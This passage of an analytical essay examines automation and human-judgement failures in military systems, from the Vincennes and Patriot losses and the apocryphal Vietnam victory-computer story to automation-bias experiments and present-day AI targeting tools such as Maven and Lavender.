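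The display design helps explain why nobody corrected the report that the airliner was descending. Rogers and his senior officers watched four large screens that showed an aircraft's course, speed and range, but not changes in its height. An officer had to look down at a small screen and compare successive numbers to see those changes. One of the large screens drew the airliner's 20-mile-wide corridor as a single line, although an aircraft could be several miles from the line and still be inside the corridor. Crowe recommended showing whether a track was climbing or descending, and said a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest.

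*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the responsibility on how the armed forces buy and develop software, and its cases include the Vincennes and the 2003 Patriot losses. Better displays could have stopped the misunderstanding from spreading, but poor displays do not explain the original report, because the person who made it had a correct screen.

His superiors also had the correct height in front of them. The officer who advised Rogers on the air threat had it on his console, but he passed on the report without looking. He told the investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Rogers had put him in that position for operations in the Gulf because he trusted his judgment. A less experienced officer had taken over his usual job, which removed a possible check. This was almost the opposite of automation bias, because the officers relied on a colleague's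 spoken report when their computer displayed the correct height.

Critics argue that Rogers created the crisis. Wikipedia's *Iran Air Flight 655* notes that some analysts blamed his "overly aggressive attitude", and that Iran accused the United States of recklessly shooting down the aircraft after provoking Iranian forces. Rogers closed on the gunboats at high speed, and his ship entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight. He kept his attention and his main screen on the boats until shortly before he fired, while the ship turned so sharply that books and equipment fell off desks.

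In Rogers's defence, a gunboat had fired on his ship's helicopter, and he asked permission before attacking. He said he had been ready to break off until the boats turned towards him. The rules allowed pursuit into territorial waters while an attacker still posed an imminent threat. This makes the gun battle easier to justify, but it may still have left him too little time to deal with the aircraft. The captain of the Sides had judged that the same aircraft was not a threat, though he was not in a gun battle and it was not heading towards his ship.

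A 1992 thesis listed in The Black Vault's *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655* attributes the shootdown to organisational and contextual factors rather than stress. Some evidence supports this, such as the blanket order to treat tracks from Iran as assumed enemies. But stress and organisation could both have contributed, since the same order gave anxious operators their starting assumption.

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had made the correct decision given the facts and time available to him. Crowe wrote that the accident was "not the result of culpable conduct" on the ship and that Iran bore the principal responsibility. An official US Department of Defense copy of the report includes a memorandum withdrawing an administrative censure that Crist had reported.

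Fogarty's report contradicted Crowe's first public account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had said that the airliner was diving, outside its corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. Fogarty found that it was climbing, inside the corridor and flying more slowly. So the crew's mistakes had reached the Pentagon and then the public before anyone checked the tapes.

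### A tenth of a second at Dhahran

Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They also expected each battery to stay in one place for only a few hours to avoid detection. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used Patriot against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that flew at about five times the speed of sound, and left the batteries in place for days. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains how this use exposed a software error.

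When the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the detection to predict where it should be next. This prediction depends on the clock, which counts time in whole tenths of a second. The computer then examines only the echoes from a small region around the predicted point, called the range gate. If it finds an object there, it confirms the Scud and begins tracking it.

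1. After 100 hours, the clock has counted 3,600,000 tenths of a second.
2. To convert this to seconds, the computer multiplies it by 0.1.
3. In binary, 0.1 is 0.000110011001100…, with the last four digits repeating for ever. The computer's registers hold only 24 binary digits, so it cuts the number short.
4. GAO's figures match a number cut after 23 binary places. Exactly a tenth would be 838,860.8 ÷ 8,388,608, but the computer keeps only 838,860 ÷ 8,388,608.
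5. Each tick is therefore short by 0.8 ÷ 8,388,608, or about 0.000000095 seconds.
6. After 3,600,000 ticks, the total error is 0.3433 seconds.

A fast missile travels a long way in a third of a second, so the gate ends up in the wrong place. GAO calculated how far it would move:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error, seconds | Shift in the range gate, metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
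| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second. At the speed GAO gives for a Scud, 3,750 miles an hour, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres. Both that figure and GAO's are far too large for Patriot to track the target, which it loses when the gate shifts by half. By GAO's table, that happens after about 20 hours, when the shift reaches 137 metres.

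Truncation alone should have done little harm, because the computer needs only the time between two detections. If both times had contained the same error, subtracting one from the other would have removed almost all of it. Over one second, the remaining error would have been about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves about two millimetres. The numerical analyst Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that programmers had added a more accurate conversion to some parts of the software but not to others. As a result, the computer was subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one, and the full error remained.

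### A fix that arrived a day late

Israeli crews used data recorders on their Patriots, but American commanders feared that recorders might shut the system down. On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so the Army could easily have calculated that it would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours. Army officials did not make this calculation. They assumed that American crews did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time.

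They nevertheless corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but it did not say how long that meant. A crew could have avoided the problem by restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock.

On the evening of 25 February, a Scud approached Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, where Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours, since about the day of the warning. Its radar searched the wrong part of the sky, and the battery did not fire. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, it also wounded 97 people. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day, after delays in arranging wartime transport.

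The correct gate would have given the battery a chance to intercept the Scud, but Scuds in that war often broke up in flight, which made them hard to hit.

GAO does not say whether the battery was set to launch automatically, but the setting made no difference because neither the computer nor the crew had a target. But the computer had automatically discarded the echoes outside the gate, which is the fourth level of the scale, where a result takes effect without human approval. The Army had delegated the choice of what to track, and the crew could not overrule that choice because they never saw it. Delegating it was sensible, since nobody could sort radar echoes by hand in the time available, but it meant that the crew's safety depended on the calculation being right.

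### The loss of an RAF Tornado

By 2003 the Army had improved Patriot's missiles and its defence against ballistic missiles. In the invasion of Iraq, the batteries faced a new difficulty, because friendly aircraft in the sky far outnumbered enemy missiles.

Early on 23 March, two RAF Tornado bombers were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery shot down the second just after it began its descent, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them, and the aircraft did not answer an IFF signal. They had about a minute to decide, and they launched in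 self-defence.

The British board of inquiry found that several safeguards had failed:

- The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, because programmers had based it on weapons from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not show. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode before take-off and found it working.
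- The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode I, a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio link through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the air traffic around them.
- The planners who set the Tornado's return route had not taken account of where the Patriots could fire.

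Patriot crews had also learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The board thought if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A crew facing a real anti-radiation missile could have died by waiting, but the board considered the criteria too loose for the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and that the battery had followed its rules when it misidentified the aircraft. The inquiry's evidence supports him. The loss belongs at the second level of the scale because the computer identified a threat and the crew ordered the launch. But the crew's approval was a weak check, because almost everything they knew about the target came from the same system. The one sign that seemed independent, the missing IFF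 reply, was caused by a fault on the Tornado.

### The F/A-18 and the Defense Science Board

In early April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 fighter. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was one of the three aircrew killed in the two incidents, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter and the fighter then bombed a radar.

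A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined all three incidents, but only a summary is public. The battery that shot down the F/A-18 had classified it as a ballistic missile, but the summary does not identify who or what gave the order to launch. According to some later accounts, the battery was set to fire automatically and did so when its crew made the launchers ready. The loss belongs at the third level of the scale if those accounts are right, or at the second, with the Tornado, if a soldier ordered the launch.

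The task force found three main weaknesses. The encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the task force was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. Batteries did not share enough information with other air defence systems, so one could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic", and its operators were trained to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack but not the invasion of Iraq, when coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles.

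A very reliable classifier can still be dangerous. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But they had only eleven targets, the nine missiles and these two aircraft, so almost one in five was friendly. A crew that saw the computer choose correctly day after day could reasonably come to trust it, even though its warnings were much more likely to be wrong than that record suggested.

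The task force still called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". It judged that eight of the nine engagements had succeeded and the ninth probably had, and no ballistic missile caused casualties or damage. It thought the designers had automated Patriot for a good reason, and that the problem was using the same procedures when many friendly aircraft were flying.

### Hawley on trust and training

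John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. According to CNAS (2017), the think tank that published his account, he also led an internal Army effort after the losses. CNAS attributed the losses to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

Hawley (2017) argues in *Patriot Wars* that a crew's presence does not prove that it is in control. As Patriot took over more of the work, its operators mostly watched a screen, which people do badly for long periods when little happens. When they had to act, they needed enough expertise to recognise that the computer might be wrong, but the Army had mainly taught them to carry out drills quickly. In Hawley's view, an automatic system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever the formal procedure.

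His argument fits the Tornado closely. The crew could have refused to fire, but they had little information and no training that would have led them to question the computer. The British board found that their training had neglected false alarms, and the Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion about operators' trust. This agreement is useful evidence, but the findings are not wholly independent because the British and American investigators had shared information.

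*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, discusses both the Patriot losses and Iran Air 655 as problems in how people and machines work together, but the two cases needed different remedies. The Vincennes's officers needed to check a colleague's report against their computer, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed a source of information other than its computer. Teaching crews to trust computers less would not have saved the airliner and might have made its destruction more likely.

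The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control, with changes to the software, displays and training. This would have helped the crew that fired on the Tornado only if they had also known where friendly aircraft were flying. The task force thought the existing communication links were "simply not there". It expected a planned successor, the Medium Extended Air Defense System, to connect batteries more closely with other forces, but the Army did not expect to complete the change until around 2015.

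## The lessons later writers drew, checked against the record

Official inquiries support writers who cite the Patriot losses as a warning about automation. Another popular warning, the story of a Pentagon computer that announced the Vietnam War was already won, is based on a joke.

### The computer that announced victory

Harry Summers, an Army colonel who had fought in Korea and Vietnam, made the story famous. His *On Strategy* (1981) called it a "bitter little story" from the closing days of the war. In his version, officials of the new Nixon administration in 1969 fed a Pentagon computer the population, industrial output, and numbers of tanks, ships and aircraft of the United States and North Vietnam. They asked when the United States would win, and the answer was "You won in 1964!" His *Vietnam Lessons* (1983) told it again and added "so the story goes".

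James Willbanks, a historian at the Army's staff college, told another version in Ken Burns and Lynn Novick's television history of the war. In it, officials load the punched cards in 1967, leave the machine running over a weekend and find a single card on Monday that reads "You won in 1965." In a third version, the administration borrows IBM's largest computer. The punchline depends on the early date, because most American combat troops arrived after the supposed victory.

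There is no good evidence that any of this happened. Summers passed the story on as hearsay, Willbanks called it apocryphal, and neither named an official, a program or a machine. It is also hard to see what the program would have calculated. Lanchester's equations can estimate how long one side's tanks will last against the other's, but a list of tanks and factories can't show when a government will give up.

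Nextgov's *The Computer That Predicted the U.S. Would Win the Vietnam War* looked for a factual basis for the story and found a short item in the Wall Street Journal of 27 October 1967. American strategists wanted a "victory index", a single figure combining infiltration, casualties, recruiting, pacified hamlets and cleared roads. Intelligence officials had failed to devise one and had orders to keep trying. Nextgov guesses that a trial calculation might have shown that the index had already peaked, which someone could have read as a victory. The item is better evidence against Willbanks's version, since it shows that officials had no agreed formula in late 1967. The mathematician Paul Werbos recalled that RAND was still looking for a measure of success in the summer of 1968.

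The joke may be based more on what commanders said. In April 1967 Westmoreland told President Johnson that his forces had reached the crossover point everywhere except the two northernmost provinces. His claim depended on disputed estimates of enemy strength. Nine months later, the communists launched their largest offensive up to that time.

Writers still use the story. Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, retells Willbanks's version in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, near the start of an argument about planning software. Gallitelli admits that the story is apocryphal but says it reveals how people oversimplify the world. Because the story is invented, it can illustrate that habit but is not evidence of it.

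Retellings also introduce errors. The Friday Times' *Lessons Of Vietnam* (2022) credits the story to Summers, then attributes the idea of systems analysis to Jay Forrester of MIT, who helped create SAGE. Systems analysis came from RAND. History News Network's *According To U.S. Big Data, We Won The Vietnam War* leaves out the computer but draws the same moral, claiming that by the data the United States had been winning for over a decade when Saigon fell. The data were more mixed. The computed hamlet scores tended to fall in the years that Dell and Querubin studied, and the CIA rejected three-quarters of the Air Force's truck claims.

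### Numbers and judgement

In the early 1970s, the social researcher Daniel Yankelovich described what writers now call the McNamara fallacy. People first measure whatever is easy to measure. They ignore the rest or give it an arbitrary value, then presume it is unimportant, and finally say it doesn't exist.

Gallitelli draws this lesson from the body count and warns that software for drafting military plans could repeat the mistake. His main example is COA-GPT, an experimental program that uses a language model to propose courses of action to a commander's staff. Army researchers tested it in a militarised version of the video game StarCraft II, so its success was also measured by a game score.

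His best evidence on the body count is a survey that Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, sent to Army generals who had served in Vietnam. Only 2 per cent thought the count was a valid measure of progress. The generals answered after American troops had left, when few people wanted to defend the count. If they had held the same view during the war, they had not let the count replace their own judgement, but reported it despite their doubts because their superiors asked for it.

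Summers mostly blamed President Johnson for failing to mobilise the public or seek a declaration of war, civilian advisers for treating limited war as a form of bargaining, and the Joint Chiefs for not protesting. In his earlier study, he accepted that McNamara's budgeting system was useful for preparing forces but objected to using the same thinking to fight a war. Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had both worked on that system, had already written that it "was not involved in the really crucial issues of the Vietnam war", such as whether to intervene. The record partly supports them, because systems analysts compared weapons and forces, while the body count followed from the military's strategy of attrition.

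Analysts also used numbers to correct bad judgement. Wartime convoy figures showed that the old fear of large convoys was mistaken, and economists later used the hamlet data to test the case for heavy bombing.

There is also a case for military metrics in general. Gallitelli cites Christopher Lawrence, who used a database of 752 battles between 1904 and 1991 to argue that force ratios and casualty rates help explain who wins. Lawrence also considers morale, training, surprise and leadership, which critics accuse analysts of leaving out. South African mathematicians have found faults in a related formula by the founder of the Dupuy Institute, which Lawrence runs.

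### Experiments on trust in automation

Psychologists have tested the claim that people defer to machines, so the evidence for it is stronger. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task that included watching gauges. Half of them also had a computer that usually announced when a gauge needed attention. All the students knew that the gauges were always right and that the computer was sometimes wrong.

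Students who had the computer responded to 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while those without it responded to 97 per cent of the same events. When the computer recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation in about two-thirds of cases, although the gauges in front of them contradicted it.

Professionals made similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator and found that they missed about 55 per cent of the automation's failures. When the simulator displayed a false engine fire warning while the other instruments showed a normal engine, every pilot who received it shut the engine down, and most later remembered signs of fire that had not been there. Some of the Vincennes's crew had similar false memories.

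In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that crews of two were just as likely as people working alone to miss events the computer failed to report and to follow its wrong advice. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still missed as many unreported events.

Other experimenters have used military tasks, often with civilian participants. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman had 18 people match weapons to targets. Some versions of the aid only organised the information, while others recommended a choice. When the aid was fairly reliable, its mistakes hurt performance more if it recommended a choice than if it only organised information. At lower reliability the two kinds of aid did equally well, perhaps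 because people had learned to check both. An aid that recommends an action may therefore need closer checking than one that informs, especially if it is usually right.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Colin Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 558 people. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then decided from memory whether to fire on one of them from a drone. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed with them, participants usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to little more than half. They had no training and no way to look at the image again, which probably made the robot more persuasive.

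People can also trust a good aid too little. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues showed students photographs taken at Fort Sill, an Army base, and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was present. The students trusted a computer aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes restored their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted. An explanation can therefore make people more willing to use a system without helping them judge when it is wrong.

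For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft in a security scenario and could change their answers after hearing from a human or computer adviser. Those who knew least about artificial intelligence were slightly more likely to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most. The sample is large, but it represents the public rather than soldiers, who are trained and have to live with the consequences of their decisions.

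A study of US Navy personnel is closer to the cases in this history. In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (2005), Mark St. John and colleagues tested 27 experienced personnel on a simulated air defence task in which a program dimmed the symbols of aircraft it rated as less threatening. The participants were sensibly wary of its ratings and spot-checked them, and their own judgements of which aircraft were dangerous hardly changed. They responded to threats 25 per cent faster than with an ordinary display. They could do this because they knew the job and could still see every aircraft, whereas the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had little information from outside its own system. Nobody in the simulation was in danger, which may also have made it easier to stop and check.

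### A person in the decision

People who worry about deference to computers often demand that a person approve every attack. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers weapons with autonomous functions but not software that only recommends targets.

According to his university, Georgia Tech, the international relations scholar and former Navy intelligence officer Jon Lindsay argues that success in war usually depends on the people who use computers, even when the computers do much of the work. In *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran*, an article for The Conversation, he writes that American forces could use artificial intelligence in the attack only because of decades of investment in infrastructure and skilled staff. The false alarms at NORAD support his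 argument, since officers recognised that the data were false.

The rule barely addresses how much the person can check. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites an investigation by +972 Magazine into Lavender, an Israeli program that flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The magazine reported that officers estimated the program's error rate at 10 per cent, which would mean about 3,700 people were wrongly flagged. It also reported that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each decision. The Israeli military disputes parts of this report. If the report is accurate, people approved the attacks but had little chance of finding the errors.

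American officials have set a goal of 1,000 high-quality targeting decisions an hour with Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software. If 20 officers shared the work, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That might be enough time to assess a tank in open desert, but probably not a building whose use may have changed.

Human review can fail for other reasons too. During the American campaign against Iran in 2026, a strike hit a school. Kane and Chaudhry put the dead at 156, including 120 children, and say the evidence so far points more to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases than to a discrete AI error. *An AI Military Gap Opens Between the U.S. and Everyone Else*, which gives a toll of up to 175, reports that reviewers missed subtle changes in satellite images and public information about the school. These explanations are compatible, but neither is an official finding.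 If they are right, people made the mistake even though they were involved throughout.

The companies that supply the software have joined the dispute. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, insisted on being able to stop the military from using it for fully autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Kane and Chaudhry think private firms should not make such policy, but argue that the government cannot claim sole authority over how these tools should be used when its own checks are inadequate.

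### Data and the questions put to them

*The Biggest Mistake the Pentagon Made in Early AI Adoption* (2026) argues that the military's early tools suffered because commands, services and contractors kept their data in separate systems, and that users lost trust in the recommendations where the data were poor. It relies on oversight reports and interviews with Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who said early efforts had underestimated the difficulty. These users may have been right to distrust the tools, but Dzindolet's students also rejected good ones.

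Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, ask whether a system's training data justify its conclusions. A program that has learned to recognise flooded buildings from pictures of Houston may fail in Germany, where the landscape looks different. GAO had made a similar complaint about the casualty curves in the Pentagon's combat model IDAGAM. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few combat models, apart from those based on physics, have been properly validated. Their paper reviews public claims about military software but does not test any of it.

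Later writers also distinguish describing a battlefield from predicting what people will do on it. More data can show that a coin is fair without revealing how the next toss will land. Weather forecasters have plentiful measurements and well-understood physical laws, yet their forecasts are reliable for only about a week. A commander who asks where the enemy will move next has neither advantage, and neither did the imaginary victory computer.

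Bad data therefore explain only some failures. The Vincennes's computer had the airliner's altitude right, and Igloo White's truck counts were fairly accurate but measured the wrong thing. Probasco and colleagues begin with an older story about misusing an answer. In Herodotus, King Croesus asks an oracle whether to attack Persia, is told that he would destroy a great empire if he did, and attacks, destroying his own.

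### Maven and the uses of history

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, is now the main subject of these comparisons. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists functions that include detecting objects in images, managing targets, supporting planning and generating text. The Pentagon's case for it is largely about speed. Defense One (2026) reports that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now receive them in minutes with possible targets already marked.

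Kane and Chaudhry say that American forces used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. They compare this with the Patriot losses of 2003, which they attribute to fielding an automated system before anyone had mapped how it could fail. They consider the new tools riskier because Patriot did a narrow job and had decades of testing, while language models do many jobs and change every few months. They also warn that operators who do not trust a system will bypass it.

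The comparison is partly sound, since the official inquiries criticised both the software and the crews' trust in it. But testing alone might not have saved the aircrews, because exercises had already exposed the weakness of the encrypted identification system and nobody had properly fixed it. Someone also needs the money and authority to act on the results.

Kane and Chaudhry cite evidence from current policy. A Pentagon strategy of January 2026 told the department to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release. A presidential memorandum in June called for reliable and controllable systems, but gave no office the job of checking them and provided no money for it. The Pentagon's independent testing office had lost about half its staff in 2025. Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for outside testing centres that would compare each new model with human analysts. Chaudhry works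 at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of artificial intelligence, but both writers support wider military use and present testing as a way to speed it up.

The Nation (2026) uses Westmoreland's predictions of an electronic battlefield to warn against faith in military technology, and says the Viet Cong defeated the new systems with simple countermeasures. The evidence from Igloo White supports this less clearly, since North Vietnam probably gained more from building roads than from tricking sensors. Westmoreland's ten-year forecast was wrong, but that is weak evidence about software built half a century later.

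Some writers think such comparisons pay too much attention to machines. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) cites Anthony King, who argues in his 2025 book on war and automation that writers have "fetishized AI as a technology" and neglected how military organisations use it. The article describes Claude as one part of a larger targeting system but still raises concerns about the speed of that system. Volmar's history of SAGE and GAO's reports on combat models and warning computers also found that many of the causes of failure lay in how organisations bought and managed their systems.

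The war in Ukraine raises a different objection. An article from National Defense University Press (NDU Press, 2026) describes both sides racing to deploy data analysis in drone warfare and to degrade the enemy's. This suggests a risk that the Vietnam stories leave out. An army that learned from them only to distrust numbers could lose to one that used numbers well.

The comparison with Vietnam is also weaker for some of Maven's functions than for others. When software marks a vehicle in a photograph, an analyst can check the photograph, and testers can count how often the software is right. Nobody could have checked a computer's predicted date for victory that way. The old warnings apply more directly to predictions of what an enemy will do or whether a plan will succeed.

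The latest published test of Maven's object recognition dates from 2024. Kane and Chaudhry report that in evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the software identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, while human analysts did so 84 per cent of the time. The software may have improved greatly since, but nobody outside the program can tell how accurate it was during the campaign against Iran.
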